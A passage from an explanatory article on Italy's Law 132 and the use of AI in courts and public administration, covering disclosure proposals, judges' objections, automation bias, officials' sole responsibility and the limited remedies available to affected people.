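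Gallone wants parliament to give such tools a formal role in court procedure. Judges have long used databases informally, and nobody thinks a search for precedents needs its own rules, but an AI system can produce something that looks like a finished decision. Gallone therefore thinks the parties should know when a judge has used one. Parliament could also limit AI to certain tasks, such as legal research. Article 15 neither requires disclosure nor sets such limits.

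For now, the ordinary courts need the justice ministry's authorisation to test or use AI. This may prevent careless experiments, but it also gives the government some influence over the tools judges use. That could reasonably concern someone suing the ministry, which may have approved the software that summarised their case.

Some Italian judges object to automated judgment more fundamentally. Sergio De Felice, who presided over the subsidy case, has written that algorithms rely on the past and cannot have human sensitivity. Judges also rely on the past when they follow precedent, but they can decide that a precedent no longer makes sense. Patroni Griffi argues more modestly that people prefer to be judged by others like themselves because they can criticise a human decision more extensively. The constitutional lawyer Massimo Luciani worries that lawyers would need new ways of arguing if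 they had to write for a machine, and Gallone expects that large firms with better AI tools would gain an advantage over small ones.

### What happens if nobody really decides?

Ragone mainly fears formalism, in which an official approves whatever the system produces, or a judge adopts its assessment without checking the assumptions behind it. Automation bias makes this likely even among conscientious people. A complex system considers thousands of variables at great speed, and its statistical assessments are hard to answer with ordinary legal arguments.

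Botti says that officials must check the system's proposal, correct it or change it completely if necessary, and explain what they did. But they should not redo the whole investigation, because then the software would only add to their work. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Luca could not have known that Marta's file needed a closer look without reading the letter from the refuge.

Law 132 requires public bodies to train their staff without extra money or people. The same article makes the person who decides "solely" responsible. If an office gives its officials 200 files a day and no extra time, this wording could turn them into the crumple zone that Elish describes, while the managers who chose the software escape notice. The law does require the government to take people's actual level of control into account when it writes new rules on criminal liability for AI. The government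 had twelve months to adopt these rules, and by mid-2026 Zampone, Amore and colleagues (2026) were writing in *Osservatorio* about provisions on police use and on civil and criminal liability.

Articles 14 and 15 contain no penalties of their own, so an official who lets software make a decision faces none under Article 14. Elsewhere, Law 132 does introduce a prison sentence of one to five years for harming someone by spreading deceptive AI-generated images, videos or voices of them without their consent.

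A court could still annul the decision, as one did for the teachers. Gallone argued in 2024 that a fully automated court judgment without human oversight would be procedurally defective under the AI Act. The EU has since postponed the relevant duties to December 2027, so until then a litigant would have to rely mainly on Article 15 and the constitution.

Annulment helps only someone who can show that no person really decided. The duty to keep the use of AI traceable should produce some evidence, but an office could try to satisfy it with a log of Luca's click. Marta's lawyer would also need to know how long he had her file open and how often he had disagreed with the score.
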